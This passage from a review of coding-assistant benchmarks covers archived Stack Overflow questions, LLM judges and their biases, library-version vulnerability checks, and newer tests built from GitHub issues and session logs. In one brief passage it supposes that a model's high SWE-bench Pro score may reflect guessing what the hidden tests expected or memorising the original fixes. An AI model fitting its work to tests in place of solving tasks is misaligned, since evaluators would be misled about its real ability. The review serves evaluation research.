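| Keywords | 57% | Raise the limits of a debugging function in Laravel | Half for "override", half for "dumper" or "dump" |
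| Blanks | 12% | Disable the back button in a Dart app | Complete "Use ___ instead of ___", with half a point for each function |
| Unit tests | 19% | Complete a C++ function | Pass the tests |
| Text similarity | 12% | Enable a tool in the IntelliJ code editor | Share enough wording with the reference answer |

The shares match whole numbers out of the 270 questions that the specialists first annotated, so they may differ slightly for the final 234.

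The text similarity method uses ROUGE, a measure of word overlap developed for judging summaries. In the IntelliJ example, a ROUGE score of 0.30 or less earns nothing and 0.51 or more earns the full point, with partial credit in between. A correct explanation in different words can therefore lose marks.

Keyword matching can give credit to a wrong reply or deny it to one that works. In the Laravel example, a reply saying that nobody can override the dumper would contain both keywords and earn the full point. Another question is about styling the direct children of a page element with Tailwind, a tool for designing web pages. GPT-4 answered that Tailwind had no direct way to do this and suggested a separate style rule. That rule would probably work, but the reply scored zero because it lacked the syntax introduced in Tailwind 3.1.

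InfiBench's scores agreed with human experts 85.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for GPT-4o's. The specialists' knowledge of each question probably explains much of this advantage. In *CodeAssistBench*, Kim, Garg and colleagues criticise both InfiBench and StackEval for requiring so much manual work.

FreshStack automates more of the process. Thakur and colleagues use GPT-4o to extract short facts from each question and its accepted answer, then score replies by how many of those facts they state. For the earlier question about "yield", the facts might be that the function produces values one at a time, that it pauses between them, and that its code doesn't start until something requests a value. A reply that fully states two of the three would score 67%. The strict version of the score gives no credit for a partly stated fact.

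An expert checked the expected facts for 60 questions about LangChain. About 90% of the facts were neither minor nor repeated, and they covered nearly 97% of the key ideas. However, the score measures only whether a reply contains the expected facts. A reply that states them all and then recommends a dangerous command would still get full marks. The score could also be close to zero for a good solution that differs from the accepted answer.

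### An LLM judge with a reference answer

StackEval's judge can consider the whole reply, and it gives a score from 0 to 3 based on accuracy, completeness and relevance. To test how reliable such judges are, Shah and colleagues had one of four models answer each of 136 StackEval questions. Experts scored the replies against the accepted answers, and another expert checked the scores.

The researchers then measured how often six LLM judges agreed with the experts on whether a reply was acceptable (a score of 2 or 3):

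| Judge | Question and reply only | With step-by-step reasoning | With reference answer | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3% | 73.9% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| WizardLM-2 | 80.7% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7% | 76.1% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

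Every judge did better with the reference answer, but only GPT-4 Turbo improved by more than two percentage points. It gained 5.3 points, or about seven of the 136 replies. Shah and colleagues give a margin of 1.8 points for the 84.4%, but this covers only the variation when the judge grades the same replies ten times. The margin due to the choice of questions is about six points. An appendix table gives a slightly higher figure for GPT-4 Turbo, 86.2%.

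The experts could also see the accepted answers, which may partly explain why the judges agreed with them more when given those answers. Because the experts may have repeated any mistakes in them, the study can't show how a faulty accepted answer affects a judge's accuracy.

### Do judges favour their own replies?

Shah and colleagues also tested for self-preference, the tendency of models to score their own work higher. They compared the score each model gave its own replies with the average score the other models gave the same replies. Without a reference answer, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 scored their own replies significantly higher than the other models did (p = 0.048 and 0.039). With a reference answer and step-by-step reasoning, none of the six models did.

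The paper concludes that reference answers may eliminate the bias, but its evidence is weak. Both significant results have p-values just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. The method also can't distinguish a judge that overrates its own answers from one that overrates all answers.

StackRepoQA's results show why that matters. Alebachew and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o grade both models' replies from 1 to 10. For questions related to the project, the average scores were:

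| Replies by | Claude as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.88 | 7.21 |
| GPT-4o | 6.77 | 7.08 |

When GPT-4o and Claude judged both models' replies, each scored the other's replies higher than its own, so the choice of judge decides which model ranks first. GPT-4o also scored its own replies higher than Claude scored them. This would look like self-preference in StackEval's test, but GPT-4o gave higher scores than Claude did to both models' replies.

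Alebachew and colleagues checked their grading on 30 randomly chosen replies. They used weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 is perfect agreement. Two software engineers agreed with each other at 0.78, and one LLM judge agreed with them at 0.77 and 0.87. This is a good result for one judge on a small sample. But the two LLM judges' average scores for Claude's replies differ by 1.33 points, so they can't both be close to the average a person would give.

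### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a judge is right 84.4% of the time on both good and bad replies, and it accepts 80% of a model's replies. If p is the true share of good replies, the judge accepts 84.4% of those and wrongly accepts 15.6% of the rest:

0.80 = 0.844p + 0.156(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.644/0.688, or about 94%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 936 would be good and 64 bad. The judge would accept 790 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, for a total of 800. The observed rate is too low because good replies far outnumber bad ones, so the judge wrongly rejects more replies than it wrongly accepts.

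Errors of this kind also make models look more alike. A true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 6.9 points.

Any error in the estimate of the judge's accuracy carries over to the correction. With 136 replies, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be between 78% and 90%, so an observed rate of 80% would correspond to a true rate between about 87% and 100%.

StackEval's results contradict the assumption that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies. If the judge accepted only 84.4% of good replies and 15.6% of bad ones, no model could score above 84.4%, yet o1-preview scored 95.5%. The judge must therefore have accepted nearly all of that model's good replies. If it does the same for other models, most of its errors are probably bad replies that it accepted.

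Each row of this table describes a judge with an overall accuracy of about 84%, assuming in the last two rows that 70% of the replies in the judge study were good:

| Right on good replies | Right on bad replies | True rate if the judge accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 84.4% | 84.4% | 94% |
| 90% | 70% | 83% |
| 96% | 57% | 70% |

The same observed score can therefore be 14 points too low or 10 points too high. To allow a correction, benchmark developers should report the judge's accuracy separately for replies that experts accepted and replies they rejected. They should also check the judge on a sample of each model's replies, because it may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's.

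### When the reference answer is out of date

A reference answer can also mislead the judge. Suppose someone asked in 2019 how to add a row to a pandas table and accepted an answer that used the "append" method. pandas removed that method in version 2.0, released in April 2023. A current model would probably recommend the "concat" function, which still works.

The reply uses a different function from the reference. If the judge treats this as a mistake, it may award 1 point, and the benchmark will count a correct reply as unacceptable. A model that repeated the old solution could get 3 points for code that fails on any recent version of pandas.

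A capable judge may accept either function. It is more likely to make a mistake if the reference directly contradicts the reply. For example, an accepted answer from before Tailwind 3.1 might say that child elements can't be styled directly. To accept a modern reply, the judge would have to treat the reference as wrong.

StackEval's judge doesn't receive the date of the accepted answer. Including the date and telling the judge to accept other working solutions would probably prevent it from rejecting some correct replies. A team can also run the judge with and without the accepted answer, then have a person read the replies it rejects only when given that answer. Some will contain mistakes that the accepted answer helped the judge spot, but others will be correct replies that differ from an outdated answer.

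### Scoring without a reference answer

PinTrace avoids the problem by not comparing replies with the accepted answer. Wang and colleagues sent its 1,000 questions to ten models with two prompts. They used the inline prompt to request a version number in a comment beside each import, and the explicit prompt to request a separate requirements file, where Python programmers usually list the libraries a program needs.

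The researchers then checked each reply in four ways:

1. Does each version exist on PyPI?
2. Does the vulnerability database list a known flaw in it?
3. Do all the libraries install together under Python 3.12?
4. Does the code pass a type checker, a program that looks for errors such as calls to missing functions without running the code?

The inline prompt gave these results:

| Model | Libraries given a version | Tasks with a known vulnerability | Tasks that install and pass the type check | Tasks that pass both checks with no known vulnerability |
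|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 46.2% | 63.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 88.4% | 50.5% | 46.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.3% | 50.7% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.9% | 55.7% | 41.8% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.2% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.3% | 51.7% | 34.4% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
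| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 52.1% | 19.7% | 12.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 57.9% | 51.7% | 25.4% | 15.2% |

About 11% of the inline version numbers matched no published release. For example, models often gave opencv-python's version as 4.8.0, but its real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. Depending on the model, 63% to 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. Upgrading within the same major series would rarely have helped, because only 63 of the 1,289 distinct vulnerable versions had a release in that series with no known flaws.

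The vulnerability rates cover all 1,000 tasks. Where a model gave no version, the study used the latest release as of February 2026. Qwen3-30B has the lowest rate, but it gave versions for the smallest share of libraries, so this default may have lowered its rate more than its own choices did. With the explicit prompt, models gave far fewer versions, and the rates fell to between 21.8% and 44.3%.

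A known flaw in a library doesn't always put the user at risk, since the program may never use the faulty part. The score also depends on the date of the vulnerability database. The same replies would probably score worse a year later, after researchers had found more flaws.

To reduce the risk, Wang and colleagues told the models to avoid vulnerable versions, but this lowered the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for some models the share rose. They also gave the models a list of safer versions, which lowered the share to between 10.9% and 27.6%.

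The study also tested whether the choice of version caused installation failures. It took failed replies whose versions had no known flaws, kept the code the same, and replaced the failing versions with others up to three releases older or newer. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of cases, depending on the model.

The paper covers questions from 2020 to 2025 partly to see whether accuracy changed over time, but it doesn't report any of these results by question year. It therefore can't show whether models choose better versions for older questions than for newer ones.

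None of the four checks shows whether a reply solves the asker's problem. To test whether code worked, Wang and colleagues used 724 BigCodeBench exercises, which come with tests, instead of the Stack Overflow tasks. With the inline prompt, the models passed 6.5% to 48.6% of the exercises, and nine of the ten passed fewer than 20%. Most failures by those nine models happened before any test could run, typically because the libraries didn't install.

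The installation and type checks were poor predictors of whether GPT-5.4's code worked on these exercises. Of the 560 replies that passed both checks, only 293 (52%) also passed the exercise's tests. Of the 164 that failed a check, 59 (36%) passed the tests anyway. The paper reports these false alarms as 8.15% of all 724 exercises.

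## Do archived questions still test what coding assistants do, and what could replace them?

Archived questions can still show whether a model knows a library or can explain a piece of code. But many assistants now read whole projects, run commands and edit files over a long conversation, and a single reply to a short question tests little of that. Researchers have built more realistic tests from GitHub projects and session logs, though most of these are small or hard to grade.

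### What programmers ask of assistants now

People write Stack Overflow questions for strangers. They have to cut their code down to a short example, leave out anything private and follow the site's rules, and other users may then edit the text. A benchmark sends the resulting question to a model and grades one reply.

An assistant in a code editor or terminal starts from the developer's project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log them. The sessions average about 13 prompts, with about nine tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command) per prompt. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the assistant's work in half of all turns. *Programming by Chat* (2026) covers 11,579 editor sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found shorter conversations, of about six or seven messages.

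Both datasets come from public repositories, and Baumann and colleagues describe their users as early adopters. Work on private company code may look different.

The most common specific request in SWE-chat was to understand existing code, at 18% of prompts. Writing new code and debugging each made up 12%. Stack Overflow also has many requests for explanations, but they are usually about a language or library in general. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from StackEval: "In Java, when should we use private instance methods in interfaces?"

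One of their own questions is whether square brackets would work as well as the function "at" in a line of C++ that looks up a value in a table. A general answer would explain that the two behave differently when the entry is missing. A model has to read the project to know that the entry is never missing there, and that square brackets are ruled out anyway because the surrounding code isn't allowed to change the table.

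Developers still have general questions. In a 2024 Stack Overflow survey of 34,168 developers, 78% wanted AI help with searching for answers, 76% with writing code and 74% with understanding an unfamiliar codebase. Archived questions match the first of these uses reasonably well.

### Do the scores still separate strong models?

StackEval leaves almost no room for higher scores. The best 2024 result from Shah and colleagues was only 4.5 points below a perfect score, or about 42 of the 925 questions. Some of those questions probably have a faulty reference answer or a grading error. The benchmark can still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it is unlikely to rank the leading models of 2026.

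Archived questions can still be hard for coding assistants. On PinTrace, which checks library versions instead of helpfulness, the best model passed every check on only about 37% of tasks.

Models also come to score near the maximum on tests based on GitHub projects. In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported problem by changing a project's code, and hidden tests check the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, developers moved from the 500-task "Verified" version to the harder SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, as models neared the maximum score. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 93.0% on the harder version by November 2026.

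### CodeAssistBench and its large gap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) built *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, a test based on 3,286 GitHub issues, public threads where people report problems or ask questions about a project. The issues come from 214 repositories in seven programming languages. A language model read each thread and listed the conditions that a good answer had to meet. For a question about playing a camera's video without its sound, one condition was that the answer had to explain how the player handles unsupported sound formats.

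A language model plays the user, posting the question and replying to the assistant. The assistant under test can read the project's files and run commands before each reply. The conversation ends when the simulated user is satisfied or after ten turns, and a judge model then grades it. If the researchers managed to build a working copy of the software, the solution also has to run.

Testing all the issues would have cost too much, so Kim and colleagues used 350 from popular repositories of any age and 194 from repositories created after November 2024:

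| Model | Any age: correct | Any age: partly correct | Recent: correct | Recent: partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.1% | 36.9% | 16.5% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 27.4% | 38.9% | 13.4% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27.1% | 40.3% | 11.3% | 33.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 35.4% | 11.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 43.4% | 7.2% | 30.9% |
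| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 40.8% | 9.3% | 25.9% |

The paper contrasts the results on recent repositories with scores of 70% to 83% on "Stack Overflow-style questions". It doesn't identify the models or the benchmark behind those scores, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Much stronger models have also replaced all six models tested. The table is less useful for judging current assistants than for working out why project questions are harder.

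Novelty explains only a small part of the gap. With the same tools, turns and grading, the six models scored 4 to 16 points lower on recent repositories than on repositories of any age, but even on the latter the best model answered only 29% correctly. This is a rough estimate of novelty's effect, because an issue in an old repository can also concern new software.

Kim and colleagues give novelty more weight because of a second experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuilt 50 of the recent problems as small new projects, using library versions that the tested model's training data should have covered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 74% of them, compared with 11.3% of the recent issues. (The paper's appendix compares the 74% with 16.5%, which is GPT-4.1 mini's score.) However, the rebuilt projects were smaller and much better documented, and a model from the same family had written them. Claude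 3.7 Sonnet solved only 25.7% of issues from repositories of any age, so familiar libraries alone can't explain the 74%.

**Project context** is probably a larger cause. The assistant could open the project's files, but it had to find the relevant ones among many, often with little documentation. The rebuilt projects made those files easier to find while keeping the original conditions for a correct answer, and the score rose to about the level the paper reports for Stack Overflow-style questions.

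Stricter grading may matter as much on real repositories. StackEval accepts any reply that would let the asker get on with their work, while CodeAssistBench's main score counts only replies that meet every condition. If partly correct replies also counted, GPT-4.1 mini would score 66% on repositories of any age and 47% on recent ones. These are upper limits on its scores under StackEval's standard, which would rule out some of the partly correct replies.

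Some conditions are also wrong. Annotators rejected 14% of the conditions they checked, and each issue has about three. If the errors are spread evenly, more than a third of the issues have at least one faulty condition, which could make a good reply fail. The judge also makes errors. It agreed with two engineers on 66% of judgments on average, while the engineers agreed with each other on 78%.

Using several turns probably doesn't lower the scores much. Conversations that ended in a correct answer took two to four turns on average, and each extra turn gave the model another chance. Kim and colleagues report no single-turn scores, so how much the extra turns helped is unknown.

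To separate these causes, a team could run one model on the same issues and change one thing at a time by hiding the project's files, allowing only one reply, or accepting partly correct answers. It should also check that the test can detect progress. On 149 issues from the human review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 12 right, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 each got 18. Kim and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that the judge is stable, but faulty conditions could also hide a real improvement.

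### Other sources of test questions

Researchers have tried at least four other sources:

- **Whole repositories.** Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-QA*, had a language model write questions about 15 Python projects and kept 720 after human review. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-QA-Pro*, produced 260 questions about 26 lesser-known projects in a similar way.
- **Code review.** RubberDuckBench has 15 questions, which Mohammed and colleagues adapted from comments that programmers made while reviewing proposed changes.
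- **Unsolved questions.** Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, chose 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on 80 Stack Exchange sites. Only 21 come from Stack Overflow, and most of the rest are about mathematics and science.
- **Session logs.** Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned logs from SWE-chat into CropChat, a set of 242 programming tasks from 61 repositories.

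Session logs are the most realistic of these, because they show what programmers asked for and how they changed their minds. In 88% of the tasks that Lu and colleagues built, some requirements came after the first message. Task descriptions written from the first message alone covered only 49% of the requirements for single-session tasks and 26% for multi-session tasks. Descriptions written from the full record covered 78% and 75%.

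Even so, CropChat doesn't test conversation. Lu and colleagues combine all the requirements into one description, so the assistant never has to ask what the user wants. CodeAssistBench keeps the conversation but simulates the user.

The repository questions are less natural. Peng and colleagues took their question types from real GitHub issues, but the model filled in templates such as "What are the subclasses that inherit from the <Class> class?" A programmer could answer that with a quick text search. They also used equal numbers of "what", "why", "where" and "how" questions, although "how" questions were more than twice as common as "what" questions in the issues.

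Lyu and colleagues report that models often score almost as well on earlier tests of repository questions without opening the repository, because they already know it or can guess. For SWE-QA-Pro, they therefore removed questions that three models answered well from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 13 points higher when it could explore the code. Some of that difference comes from the selection, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models used for filtering, and the filter kept questions on which its unaided answers had scored badly.

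### Which sources have reliable answers?

RubberDuckBench has the most carefully checked answers. Mohammed and colleagues wrote a detailed marking scheme for each question and small programs to confirm the facts, which took about 12 hours per question. At that rate, a set of 390 questions, enough to detect a 10-point difference between two periods, would take about 4,680 hours. With only 15 questions, the researchers could not show that any of the three best models, which scored 68% to 69%, was better than the next nine.

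Kim and colleagues filter GitHub issues by whether the person who posted the issue confirmed that the problem was solved. This confirmation is similar to accepting an answer on Stack Overflow and has the same weakness. For SWE-QA, a language model drafted the answers, and experienced developers then corrected them.

UQ's questions have no reference answers. Nie and colleagues use language models to reject bad answers, but on a separate exam with known answers, only 40% of the answers their strictest method accepted were correct. At least one model's answer passed the automatic checks for 144 of the 500 questions. People had reviewed 91 of these questions by September 2025 and confirmed a correct answer to 10.

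The need for human review also distorts the ranking. On UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, GPT-5 passed the automatic checks on 88 questions and o3-pro on 75, but o3-pro ranks first with four confirmed answers, while GPT-5 has none. The page doesn't show how many of GPT-5's answers anyone has reviewed.

CropChat uses hidden tests, but a language model had to write them because most of the original code changes included none. Lu and colleagues examined 30 tasks whose tests they had revised, and used GPT-6 Astra to label each solution as right or wrong. By those labels, the revised tests rejected 34% of one model's correct solutions and 49% of another's. The best score on CropChat, 39.3% for Kimi K3, may therefore be well below the share of tasks the model actually solved.

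SWE-bench Pro's tests did little better in the same study, rejecting about a third of another model's correct solutions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.0%, so the tests can hardly have rejected as large a share of its correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra may have mislabelled some solutions, or Claude Fable 5.2 may have been better at guessing what the tests expected. Claude Fable 5.2 may also have seen the original fixes in training.

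Scores on these tasks also depend on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. On CropChat, Kimi K3's score ranged from 30.9% to 39.3% across harnesses. A fair comparison of models has to use the same harness for all of them or report results from several.

### Supply, consent and contamination

SWE-chat gained an average of about 2,200 sessions a month over its first eight months, more than twice the number of questions that Stack Overflow received in September 2026. But few sessions make good test items. Lu and colleagues got 242 tasks from 5,851 sessions, or about one for every 24. If that rate held, a month of new logs would provide about 90 tasks.

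Recent GitHub issues are also scarcer than they seem. Kim and colleagues began with 3,500 repositories created after November 2024 and kept only 308 issues, roughly half of them about Python.

Companies have far more data than they publish. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations with coding assistants but released only summary figures. Another project published 4,265 conversations without the prompts or the assistants' replies. Withholding the text protects private code, but nobody can build a test from the published data.

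Consent is clearest when developers choose to share their logs, as they did for SWE-chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined those logs with 14,789 sessions from public repositories, where a tool called SpecStory had saved them as files. Developers who made those files public didn't thereby agree to take part in research, and some may not have realised that their chats were there. Stack Overflow's contributors, by contrast, published their posts under a licence that explicitly allows reuse.

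Public logs and issues don't solve the contamination problem, because developers can train models on them as easily as on Stack Overflow. The logs may be worse in one respect, since they can contain the request, the failed attempts and the final code in one place. Unsolved questions start out safer because they have no known answer to memorise. But UQ's website publishes the models' attempts, so a later model could learn a correct answer from them.

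Private logs are the safest option for a company choosing an assistant. Lu and colleagues built 56 tasks from one company's internal project, and the engineers who had written the code accepted the task description in every review that reached that step. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 15% to 21% of these tasks, compared with 25% to 26% on CropChat. Of its working solutions, 13% failed a code-quality check, compared with 2% across all models on CropChat, perhaps because the company's project had stricter conventions. Outsiders can't verify such results, so a private benchmark is better suited to an internal decision than to a published ranking.

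### The case for keeping the archive

None of these sources matches the archive's combination of size, fixed snapshots, exact dates and clear licensing. Every post and edit in the archive is dated, so a researcher can reconstruct what people knew in 2018 or 2022. PinTrace's 1,000 questions involve 267 libraries, while SWE-QA covers 15 projects and RubberDuckBench covers 13.

The archive is also easier to use for old software. Kim and colleagues could build working copies for 98% of the issues that needed one in recent repositories, but only 78% in repositories of any age, mostly because components had become outdated or unavailable. An archived question usually needs only the library, and a benchmark that grades explanations doesn't need to run anything.

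Tests of version choice, such as PinTrace, are among the best remaining uses of archived questions. A model gets no credit just for recalling the accepted answer, and testers can update the list of known flaws without changing the questions.

The archive is especially good for testing whether assistants repeat obsolete advice. A team could select questions whose accepted answers are out of date, ask a model those questions while specifying a current library version, and count how often it recommends the old method. Contamination spoils most tests, but here it is part of what the team wants to measure, because a model that saw the old answers in training may repeat them.

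The same approach also works for older versions of libraries. Many programmers maintain software that they can't easily upgrade, and a model that writes only for the latest release may give them code that fails. If the asker mentions using pandas 1.3.5, a good reply should avoid methods added later. A team could run the code in the reply with each version to see whether the model had adapted its answer.

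Archived questions can also form part of a more realistic test. A team could put the asker's code into a small project, install the library version from when the question was posted, block internet access, and let the assistant run the code and read the error before answering. This would test how the assistant uses its tools, though the project would still be smaller and tidier than most real ones.
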